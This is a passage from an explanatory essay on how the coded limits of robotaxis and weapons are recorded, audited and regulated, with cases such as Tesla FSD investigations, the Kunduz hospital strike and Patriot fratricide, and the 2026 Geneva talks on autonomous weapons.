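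Take the rule that a halted car must stay halted for a school bus with active signals. Suppose video from the bus shows its lights flashing as a car drives off:

| Condition in the log | Result of the rule | Command | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No active signals | Move permitted | Move | Recognition |
| Active signals | Move permitted | Move | The rule is missing, wrong or outranked |
| Active signals | Move blocked | Move | Enforcement |
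| Active signals, changed to none after a remote answer | Move permitted | Move | A person overrode the detector |

Without the video, the first row would look like normal driving, because the log contains what the software reported and the software had reported no bus.

The same problem affects recorders that save video only when something notable happens. Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 stopped buses and fails to detect 100 of them. If detecting a bus triggers the recorder, the archive will contain 9,900 encounters and no misses. Saving some trips at random avoids this, as does comparing the log with footage from someone else's cameras, such as a school district's.

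A company could also alter its log after a crash. A regulator can detect this if each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it and the company sends the regulator the latest fingerprint every day. If anyone later changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. This method exposes rewritten entries, but it doesn't reveal events the machine never recorded or stop a company from withholding the log, as Cruise withheld its dragging footage from some audiences.

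In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry an "ethical black box". Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously store sensor data and the robot's relevant internal state. They argued that without one, investigators would struggle to find out why a robot had acted as it did, which would make it hard to hold anyone accountable.

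For a coded limit, "relevant internal state" fairly clearly means the rule's conditions and result. For a learned policy, it could mean millions of numbers that nobody can read. The recorder is still useful if it keeps the exact inputs and the network's version, because investigators can then rerun the network, erase a pedestrian or change a light in those inputs, and see whether the plan changes. This lets them experiment on the decision that caused the crash, even though the log doesn't contain the reason for it.

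The engineering association IEEE published a standard for transparency in autonomous systems, IEEE 7001, in 2022. It defines separate transparency levels for five audiences: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and other expert advisers. The levels run from 0, meaning no transparency, to 5. A robot might score 4 for investigators and 1 for bystanders. Buyers and regulators can use the levels to specify what they require, but the standard is voluntary. A high score means only that information is available, not that the robot behaves well.

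### What the law makes companies record

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in June 2023, is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It covers many robots but excludes weapons and ordinary road vehicles, which have their own approval rules. Several of its requirements address the audit questions. A machine must be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely, and must collect evidence of any intervention in that software. Logs of interventions and of new versions of safety software must remain available for five years after each upload.

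The regulation goes further for autonomous machines with "self-evolving behaviour", though lawyers may well argue about whether this includes a network that stops learning before the sale. The machines' behaviour must stay within their defined task and movement space. Their software-based safety systems must also record data about safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. The regulation gives national authorities, but not the public, a right to obtain these records. Authorities must give reasons for a request and can make one only to check that the machine complies with the regulation.

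UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021 in many countries but not the United States, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. The car must record when the system switches on or off, when it asks the driver to take over, and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. These records show whether the human or the machine was driving, but they are much too sparse to explain why the machine braked late. A companion rule, Regulation No. 156, lets inspectors read an identification number for the car's approved software from the car itself. UN negotiators have since drafted broader rules for driverless systems that would also require a documented safety argument from the manufacturer and reports from vehicles in service.

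In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, saw a driverless Waymo car make an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver. Since 1 July 2026 officers in the state have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company, which must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles. A notice is not a fine, and it depends on an officer being present. But it creates a record of violations that the company didn't write and that doesn't depend on the car's own detectors.

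American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, so audits often come after deployment. NHTSA's *OVSC Resume* (2026) announces an examination of the data behind Tesla's certification of the Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened the examination on 3 September 2026, the day the cars began carrying paying passengers.

### From judging decisions to checking rules

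An overseer without a readable rule has to judge decisions one at a time. A driver supervising FSD does this continuously. If a car stopped at a red light starts to accelerate at 2 m/s², the driver may have only about two seconds to notice and brake before it has travelled four metres and entered the junction. NHTSA's investigation therefore focuses on whether unexpected manoeuvres leave drivers enough time to intervene. NHTSA also reviews decisions individually after the event, by asking Tesla for a separate timeline for each crash.

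Reviewing every action does not scale well. Suppose 500 delivery robots each cross 200 streets a day. At 30 seconds per crossing, reviewing all 100,000 crossings would take more than 800 hours every day. With a written limit, an auditor can read the rule once, check each new software version for it, and review a random sample of crossings. A sample of 3,000 takes 25 hours to review. If it contains no violations, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one in a thousand on the violation rate.

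A violation rate of one in a thousand would still allow 100 violations a day, so the sample alone is not very reassuring. With a coded limit, the auditor can also confirm from the code that the robot will not enter a crossing while its software classifies the light as red. The sample is then needed mainly to test how well the software recognises lights. With a learned policy, the auditor has the sample, some experiments and perhaps hints from interpretability, and has to start again after retraining. The main advantage of a readable limit is that less of the audit depends on statistics.

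People who judge individual decisions may notice harm that no rule mentions, such as robots blocking a sidewalk while obeying every limit. An overseer who instead checks only the rule and its record will miss that harm, so complaints from the public remain necessary however good the rules are.

### Missing access

Auditors need access to the material they audit. In 2021 Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its entire response about Autopilot confidential, as Carrier Management reported. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla sought the same protection for marked parts of its answers in an investigation of FSD in poor visibility. NHTSA can still read the documents, since a company must give it a full version along with a redacted one, but such requests prevent everyone else from checking the agency's conclusions.

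The public records of fatal crashes have similar gaps. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's own data confirm that driver assistance was on. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes another fatal crash whose record is redacted. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises the same concern about what the public can learn from federal files. A reader who knows only that "Autopilot or FSD" was engaged cannot tell which system was running, let alone whether it failed to detect the stop sign or detected it and did not stop. Tesla has a reasonable case for keeping its network's design secret, but a much weaker one for withholding the basic facts of how someone died.

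Reports can also arrive too late to be useful. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) concerns many Tesla crash reports that the agency received several months or more after the crashes.

When there is no written rule to request, investigators look for other documents that explain the design. NHTSA says its investigation of Tesla's FSD in poor visibility reached its final stage in March 2026, after nine crashes, one of them fatal. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports that in July the agency demanded an internal document called "Radar Saves Us" from Tesla, which had removed radar from its cars. A document like this might show what engineers knew about the system's weaknesses, but a regulator has to learn that it exists before asking for it.

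### False confidence

People can trust a rule too much because they can read it. For example, they can easily take "No relevant pedestrians are detected near the intersection" to mean "there are no pedestrians", which ignores the detector's miss rate.

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found a more general version of this problem in experiments with several thousand people, published in 2021. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. Some could see how the model calculated its prediction, and others saw only the result. Those who could see the calculation were better at anticipating the model's predictions but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, perhaps because the extra detail distracted them. Estimating apartment prices is very different from auditing robotaxis, but the finding is a good reason to give auditors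 test cases along with the code.

Aggregate statistics can mislead in a similar way. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), the senator cited a Reuters investigation and accused Tesla of promoting FSD with misleading and incomplete safety figures. He warned that such claims may affect how drivers use the system. A driver who believes the car is far safer than a human has less reason to watch the traffic lights.

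### People who exploit a known rule

In July 2023 members of the San Francisco group Safe Street Rebel protested against the expansion of robotaxi services by placing traffic cones on the bonnets of Cruise and Waymo robotaxis. The cars stopped and generally did not move until someone removed the cone. The group posted videos to teach others the method. Waymo called the practice vandalism.

Other people have used the cars' caution for worse purposes. In 2024 men in San Francisco stood in front of a Waymo car to keep it from moving while they harassed the woman inside. The car could not drive away without the risk of hitting them.

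Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planner, had predicted something like this in a 2016 paper that treats a crosswalk as a game of chicken. Suppose stepping out in front of a car saves a pedestrian an amount of time worth b, the car fails to yield with probability p, and a collision costs the pedestrian c. Stepping out pays if:

b > p × c

With human drivers, a pedestrian who steps into the road has a small chance of being hit, but the harm would be enormous, so most people wait. If everyone knows that a robotaxi always yields, that chance is close to zero and pedestrians nearly always gain by stepping out. A more reliable limit therefore gives people more reason to take advantage of it.

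The risk of exploitation is a real objection to predictable machines, but it gives little support to keeping their limits secret. Protesters in San Francisco did not need Waymo's source code to find out that a cone would stop its cars. Anyone can learn how a robotaxi treats pedestrians by watching a few junctions for an afternoon. People can also exploit learned behaviour. They can discover its patterns by the same trial and error, and they can put stickers on a stop sign to exploit weaknesses that nobody built in deliberately.

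Secrecy may be more useful for exact thresholds. If drivers knew that a robotaxi gives way whenever another car leaves it a gap of less than two seconds, some would cut in with a gap of 1.9 seconds to make it yield. A company could publish the rule and give regulators the number in confidence, with little loss of public accountability.

Better still, designers can reduce what people gain by exploiting a limit without weakening the limit itself. If protesters stop a car by putting a cone on its bonnet, the car could recognise the cone and call for help at once, so that it blocks the street for less time. If strangers surround a car with a passenger inside, remote staff could lock the doors, call the police and reverse the car if the road behind is clear. Cities can also punish people who deliberately trap a vehicle, using the footage its cameras will usually have recorded.

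## Weapons programmed not to attack protected people and places

International humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war, forbids attacks on hospitals, ambulances and soldiers who are surrendering. People sometimes fail to apply these prohibitions because they are hurried, misinformed or frightened. An army could also program some of the prohibitions into its weapons. These limits would face harder conditions than a robotaxi's. An enemy gains far more from exploiting a known rule than a protester does from stopping a car with a traffic cone, and one failure can kill dozens of people.

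### A weapon that calls off a strike

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, ask why a missile with an advanced seeker, the sensor that guides it to its target, could not also recognise a red cross and abort a strike that a human has ordered. They call their proposal MinAI, for "minimally-just" artificial intelligence. It would work like this:

1. People choose the target and send it to the weapon.
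2. As the weapon approaches, its software checks the target area for a protected emblem, a listed site such as a hospital or school, or a sign of surrender.
3. If the software detects one that the planners of the strike did not expect, the weapon disregards the order and follows a failsafe specification instead.
4. The system logs what happened, so that people can review it.

One example is a guided bomb that hits a railway bridge just as a passenger train arrives. A train at 100 km/h covers more than 800 metres while a bomb glides for 30 seconds, so an operator can release the bomb at an empty bridge and still hit the train. The weapon has newer information than the operator had at release, but to avoid hitting a train it would have to recognise trains, which carry no protective emblem.

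The failsafe needs as much thought as the check. A missile cannot stop in flight and wait for instructions, so its failsafe might be to steer into a field or self-destruct in the air. Either could kill someone the planners never considered.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin had already designed a more ambitious system, an "ethical governor" that sits between a robot's planning software and its weapon. It checks each proposed lethal action against a coded version of the laws of war and the rules of engagement (a mission's orders about when to fire). The robot may fire only if no rule forbids it and at least one rule requires it. The software then estimates the harm to civilians and looks for a weapon and aiming point that keep the harm proportionate. If it finds none, it blocks the shot. Arkin hoped that robots with such a governor might eventually behave better than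 soldiers who are angry or afraid for their lives.

Galliott and Scholz acknowledge that the wider design could carry out an ethically required attack even if the engineers had not foreseen the need for it. They still prefer the narrower device for several reasons. It needs only a short list of things to avoid, so its software has less to interpret. A governor that reasons about everything permissible has more ways to introduce a fatal error, particularly when interests conflict. With MinAI, people also still choose the targets, and the army's normal targeting procedures control the risks.

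Proportionality shows why the wider task is hard. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The ICRC position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* explains that both sides of this comparison depend on circumstances. The harm depends on who is near the target at the time, and destroying the same kind of object may bring a large advantage one day and hardly any a few days later. A programmer would have to put both quantities on one scale, as with the weights in a delivery robot's planner, and so decide how many civilian deaths would be acceptable for destroying a target such as a bridge.

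Galliott and Scholz also doubted that neural networks could cope well with open environments such as war zones, and thought the computers for a more general AI might not fit on a disposable weapon. These technical doubts are less convincing now that armed forces have used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). However, better hardware doesn't settle the question about the bridge.

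### Why a poor detector can still make a useful veto

A veto can only remove strikes from the list that people have ordered. If its detector misses an emblem, the result is the strike that would have happened anyway. A weapon that chooses its own targets has no such list, and its limit may be the main thing that stops it from attacking an ambulance. The same detector can therefore be worth having in one weapon and unacceptable in the other, as these invented numbers show:

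| | Veto on targets that people choose | Limit on a weapon that chooses targets |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters with protected objects | 5 mistaken orders in 1,000 strikes | 1,000 ambulances within reach |
| Chance of an attack without the limit | 100% | 10% |
| Detector's miss rate | 30% | 30% |
| Expected attacks on protected objects | 1.5 | 30 |

The detector prevents 70% of the attacks in both columns. The army in the first column would have carried out its 1,000 strikes anyway, so the veto reduces five wrongful attacks to 1.5. But the army in the second column may have sent the weapon out only because it trusted the limit. If so, it would otherwise have kept the weapon at home, and the 30 attacks result from relying on the detector.

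The figures in the first column hold only if people remain as careful as before. If they relax because they expect the weapon to catch their mistakes, and give 17 mistaken orders instead of five, about five wrongful attacks get through and the benefit is gone. Needless vetoes also do harm, since a wrongly aborted strike might have destroyed a rocket launcher aimed at a town. A designer who lowers the threshold so that the software misses fewer emblems will also cause more needless vetoes.

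The argument for a veto is also easy to stretch too far. An army that has found its veto works may start to let the weapon pick its own targets on the strength of that record. But a record of vetoing attacks is little evidence that the weapon can choose targets well.

### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran it, counted 42 dead. The crew had meant to attack a government intelligence building about 400 metres away, which Taliban fighters had reportedly taken.

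The hospital was on the American no-strike list, and MSF had sent its coordinates to the military again only days earlier. US Central Command's investigation, which it published with redactions in April 2016, traced how the list failed to protect the hospital:

- The aircraft took off early to answer an emergency, without the usual briefing and without the no-strike data.
- Its data link then failed, so nobody could send the crew the list or receive the aircraft's video.
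- The crew believed that someone had fired a missile at them and moved several miles away. From there, the targeting system turned the correct coordinates of the intelligence building into a point in an open field.
- The crew looked for a large building nearby that fitted the description they had, and settled on the hospital.
- About a minute before firing, they reported the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters. Staff there had access to the no-strike list but did not notice the match.

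A program can compare one position with every entry on such a list in a fraction of a second, so a veto seems well suited to this case. The software would have had to check where the gun was actually pointing just before it fired, because the coordinates that the crew first received belonged to the intelligence building and would have passed. The shells had no seekers, so the check would have belonged in the aircraft's fire-control system.

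Emblem recognition would probably not have helped. The investigators found no internationally recognised emblem that the crew could readily have seen at night. MSF had put flags on the roof, but these showed the charity's name rather than a red cross or red crescent.

The list would also have had to be on board. A designer could make the guns refuse to fire until the crew loads a current list, but this crew had taken off in a hurry to support soldiers who might have been under attack. Keeping the last list permanently in the aircraft would be better. A copy several weeks old would not include a field hospital set up since then, but it would probably have included this hospital, which opened in 2011.

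### Missing, false and doubtful signs

The Kunduz hospital was marked, but not with the protective emblem, and other protected objects have no markings at all. The Geneva Conventions protect an ambulance because of its medical work, and the emblem only makes that work visible. In several recent wars, ambulance crews have removed or covered their emblems because they believed the markings drew fire. A weapon that looks only for emblems would not protect these crews, and a list of protected sites does not cover vehicles that move.

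The veto can also mislead operators. Suppose 60% of ambulances carry an emblem and the detector finds 70% of those, so that it catches 42% of all ambulances. If an operator suspects that a vehicle is an ambulance and the weapon does not veto the attack, the odds that the vehicle is an ambulance fall by less than half. An operator who treats the lack of a veto as permission will make mistakes that a more cautious operator would not.

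Enemies can deliberately make software miss an emblem, for example by painting over it so that people still see it but the software does not. Galliott and Scholz reply that when stickers on stop signs fooled a classifier, detectors still recognised the signs. They also want the code and training images to be public so that more researchers can find weaknesses. That would give attackers the same material, but an army might accept this if its weapons missed fewer emblems as a result.

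Fake emblems are a harder problem, because if missiles reliably avoid buildings marked with a red cross, a commander has good reason to paint one on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz call this perfidy, but strictly, perfidy means using such a trick to kill, injure or capture an opponent. A separate rule forbids using the emblem merely to shield a site from attack. Galliott and Scholz suggest checking suspicious sites against the Red Cross's own information and using wide-area surveillance to look for new emblems.

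Step 3 provides a better reply, because the weapon aborts only when the protected object is unexpected. After an abort, planners can examine the site and, if they conclude that the emblem is false, order a second strike with the emblem marked as expected. A fake emblem then delays the attack, which may be enough to save a mobile rocket launcher but not an ammunition store. However, anyone who can mark an emblem as expected can also bypass the limit and send the weapon into a real hospital. An auditor would want to know who has that power, and the log should record each use and the reasons for it.

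The law contains exceptions that a fixed rule leaves out. A hospital can lose its protection if fighters use it for acts harmful to the enemy, though normally only after a warning that gives them reasonable time to stop. A veto that always prevents a weapon from attacking a hospital it encounters unexpectedly is therefore stricter than the law. This error seems tolerable because people can still lift the veto after giving the warning.

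Surrender, by contrast, may involve no object to recognise. The ICRC points out that soldiers have no single agreed way to surrender. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, treat it as a request to talk. To a sensor, a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may resemble one about to shoulder a weapon. A wounded soldier may lie still or gesture incoherently, and can change from a lawful target to a protected person within seconds.

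The ICRC concludes that machines cannot judge such scenes reliably. This is a strong objection to a weapon that selects people as targets, because the weapon would have to recognise every form of surrender, but a weaker one to a veto that recognises only a few clear signs. Galliott and Scholz mention surrender beacons, which would replace an ambiguous gesture with a clear signal. Soldiers would need to carry a beacon and trust the enemy's weapons to receive its signal.

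### Emblems that machines can read

The same idea applies to hospitals and ambulances. An annex to the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, as amended in 1993, permits emblems made of materials that technical instruments can detect. It advises painting the red part over black primer so that infrared instruments can distinguish it more easily. It also provides for flashing blue lights and radar identification on medical aircraft, and for underwater sound signals from hospital ships.

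Ordinary paint does little for the thermal cameras that many drones and gunships use at night. These cameras measure the infrared radiation that a surface emits, plus what it reflects from the sky:

radiation ∝ ε · T⁴ + (1 − ε) · T_sky⁴

T is the surface's temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), T_sky is the effective temperature of the sky, and ε is the surface's emissivity, which is 1 for a perfect emitter and 0 for a perfect mirror. Red and white paint both have an emissivity of around 0.95, so a red cross painted on a white roof nearly disappears when both are at the same temperature. Metallic tape has an emissivity of perhaps 0.1 and mostly reflects the sky. On a roof at 17°C under a clear sky at −23°C, the paint appears to be at about 15°C and the tape at −18°C, so a cross made of tape stands out. Under low cloud at 10°C, the difference shrinks from 33 degrees to 6.

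An emblem that works in visible light, infrared and radio is harder to miss, because darkness, cloud and jamming rarely affect all three, but it is not much harder to fake, since anyone can buy metallic tape. Cryptography could make the radio signal harder to fake. In 2023 the computer scientists Felix Linker and David Basin published a design for a digital emblem for marking the computer networks of hospitals. An attacker can verify its signatures without revealing that an attack is planned. A beacon on an ambulance could use a similar method and include its position in the signed message, so that a copy broadcast from an ammunition store would still give the ambulance's position.

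But the signatures have to come from an issuer that both sides trust. Crews who took the red cross off their doors are also unlikely to want a beacon, because it reveals the ambulance's location to every receiver.

### Patriot and the friendly aircraft

A weapon that classifies its own targets needs good rules for recognising an enemy as well as for sparing everyone else. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Its software classified objects by comparing radar measurements, such as speed and flight path, with criteria that engineers had written.

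On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base and killed both crew members. The British board of inquiry found that the software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent towards its airfield matched them. The aircraft's identification transponder had probably failed. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so its crew did not have the wider picture of the airspace, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

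On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile.

Both weapons did roughly what their criteria prescribed, and a person supervised each of them. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that operators had been trained to trust the software. It also compared the roughly 41,000 sorties that coalition aircraft flew with the nine ballistic missiles that Iraq fired at areas Patriot was defending. Patriot attacked two friendly aircraft, an error about once in 20,000 sorties. But Iraq fired so few missiles that, even at that rate, Patriot attacked two friendly aircraft for nine enemy missiles.

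Written criteria helped the British board identify the fault and propose basing them instead on the missiles that Iraq was known to have. Anyone with access to the criteria and the flight paths of returning aircraft could have found the overlap before the war.

### Why a mine is an autonomous weapon

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention after a person has activated it. The weapon attacks when something in its surroundings matches a general "target profile", such as a shape, heat signature or weight. The definition does not mention artificial intelligence. It covers guns that automatically shoot down missiles approaching a ship, some loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target), and mines, which the ICRC calls unsophisticated autonomous weapons.

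Even a simple mine counts, because the person who lays it does not choose the victim or the time. The Patriot air defence system had far more elaborate criteria, but its designers also did not know what would eventually match them.

So a programmed weapon is not necessarily predictable to the people it could harm. When activating such a weapon, the user has to judge whether every attack it might make would be lawful. For a mine, this would require knowing who will step on it, perhaps decades later. Most states gave up on making anti-personnel mines safe through better rules for laying them, and banned them in a 1997 treaty.

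Galliott and Scholz's weapon falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, as long as it only vetoes targets chosen by a person. The ICRC excludes weapons whose autonomy is limited to functions such as navigating or locking on to a target that someone has already defined.

### What the ICRC would ban and limit

The ICRC's position paper, which first appeared in October 2025 and which it later reissued with a summary, proposes a treaty with two bans. One covers autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The other covers autonomous weapons that target people. All other autonomous weapons would face limits:

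| What the treaty would limit | The ICRC's proposal |
|---|---|
| Targets | Only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships |
| Area, duration and scale | Limits on where, for how long and how extensively the weapon operates |
| Situations | Only where there are no civilians or civilian objects |
| Supervision | A person can intervene in time and deactivate the weapon, or it destroys or neutralises itself where necessary |

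Limiting a weapon's targets makes recognition easier. A weapon that responds to the sound and shape of a particular military submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship. But a weapon that targets the utility trucks soldiers have borrowed may well attack the same model of truck full of fleeing civilians, because the trucks differ only in who is inside.

The limits on area and duration reduce the number of protected people and places a weapon encounters, and so reduce the expected number of wrongful attacks from every other source of error. Suppose that an average of one ambulance every two hours enters each square kilometre of a region. A weapon active over 100 square kilometres for ten hours would meet an average of 500 ambulances. Over four square kilometres for half an hour, it would meet an average of one. If the weapon would attack 10% of ambulances without a programmed rule against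 it, and its detector misses 1% of them, the smaller area and shorter duration cut the expected number of wrongful attacks from 0.5 to 0.001 with no improvement in the software. The weapon can enforce these limits with a clock and a position fix, although an enemy may jam or fake the satellite signals used for the fix.

The first ban is more open to dispute, because it seems to require an explanation as well as good results. A learned classifier might identify submarines more accurately than any written profile even though nobody can explain how, so refusing to use it could lead to more errors. The ICRC holds that using a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain is "tantamount to blind firing". It also considers weapons that change how they function by learning after launch likely to be unlawful by nature.

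A good argument for the ICRC's stricter standard in war is that accuracy in tests is evidence only about similar conditions, and an enemy will try to change the conditions. A user who knows which measurements the weapon relies on can consider whether smoke, decoys or false signals would distort them, while a user with an unexplained classifier may have to find out in combat. The argument is weaker for a weapon used in an empty stretch of sea, where a mistake is unlikely to hurt anyone. The word "sufficiently" allows for that distinction, but it also lets each army decide that its own weapons meet the standard.

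Patriot would have met several of the ICRC's proposed limits because it was supervised and intended for use against missiles. The limits meant to protect civilians would not have protected the Tornado. An army has to keep its own aircraft out of such a weapon's range or give the weapon a reliable way to identify them.

### The American directive

The United States regulates its own autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 text mainly requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban any category of weapon or require a person to approve each attack.

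The directive contains some firmer engineering requirements. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must stop or request further instructions from the operator. After software changes, testers must check that the weapon's safety features still work.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Weapons that only attack targets chosen by a person are exempt, so a missile with Galliott and Scholz's veto would not normally need this approval. Supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden attacks by objects such as missiles are exempt too. This second exemption is understandable, because such defences have existed for decades and their operators have little time to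 deliberate. But the Patriot crew in Kuwait also had little time when they fired in what they believed was self-defence.

The Pentagon wrote these rules for itself and can rewrite or waive them. A treaty would be harder to change, which is one reason other governments want one.

### Geneva, November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus, so any one party can block an agreement. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The convention's review conference had to decide what to do with the result when it opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026.

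| States | Position |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | Negotiate a binding protocol in 2027 |
| United Kingdom, Germany, France | Negotiate an instrument and leave open whether it binds |
| United States | Hold talks for five years on a non-binding agreement |
| Russia | Existing law is enough; no mandate to negotiate |
| Israel | Existing law is enough |

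The seven states had asked for 25 days of negotiations over three sessions, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026), but the conference's chair proposed two years instead. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, says that only about a dozen states oppose binding rules, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). Jurist reports that the campaign counted 98 states at the conference that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. In 2022, China had suggested banning only weapons that combined several extreme features, one of which was that nobody could stop them after launch, so a weapon with a working off switch would presumably escape such a ban.

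*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night. It appeared in a newsletter whose publisher, Lex International, advocates a treaty, but it gives specific wording and times. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the first was replaced with "elaborate" and the second was deleted.

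The conference adopted the remaining text, a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be legally binding. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) calls this a collapse, citing the Guardian. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules.

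The new mandate goes slightly further than the 2023 one, since the experts are now to produce an instrument and not just elements of one. But it no longer mentions the prohibitions and restrictions that the ICRC wants, and the consensus rule lets Russia or the United States keep them out again in 2028.

A veto on protected sites does not have to wait for that. The first Additional Protocol already requires its parties to review the legality of every new weapon, and the United States, which has not ratified it, does so under its own policy. Galliott and Scholz want these reviews to make detecting protected objects a recommended standard, with states sharing data and algorithms to reduce the cost. An army could start with the check that was needed at Kunduz, a stored list of protected sites that the fire-control system consults before every shot.
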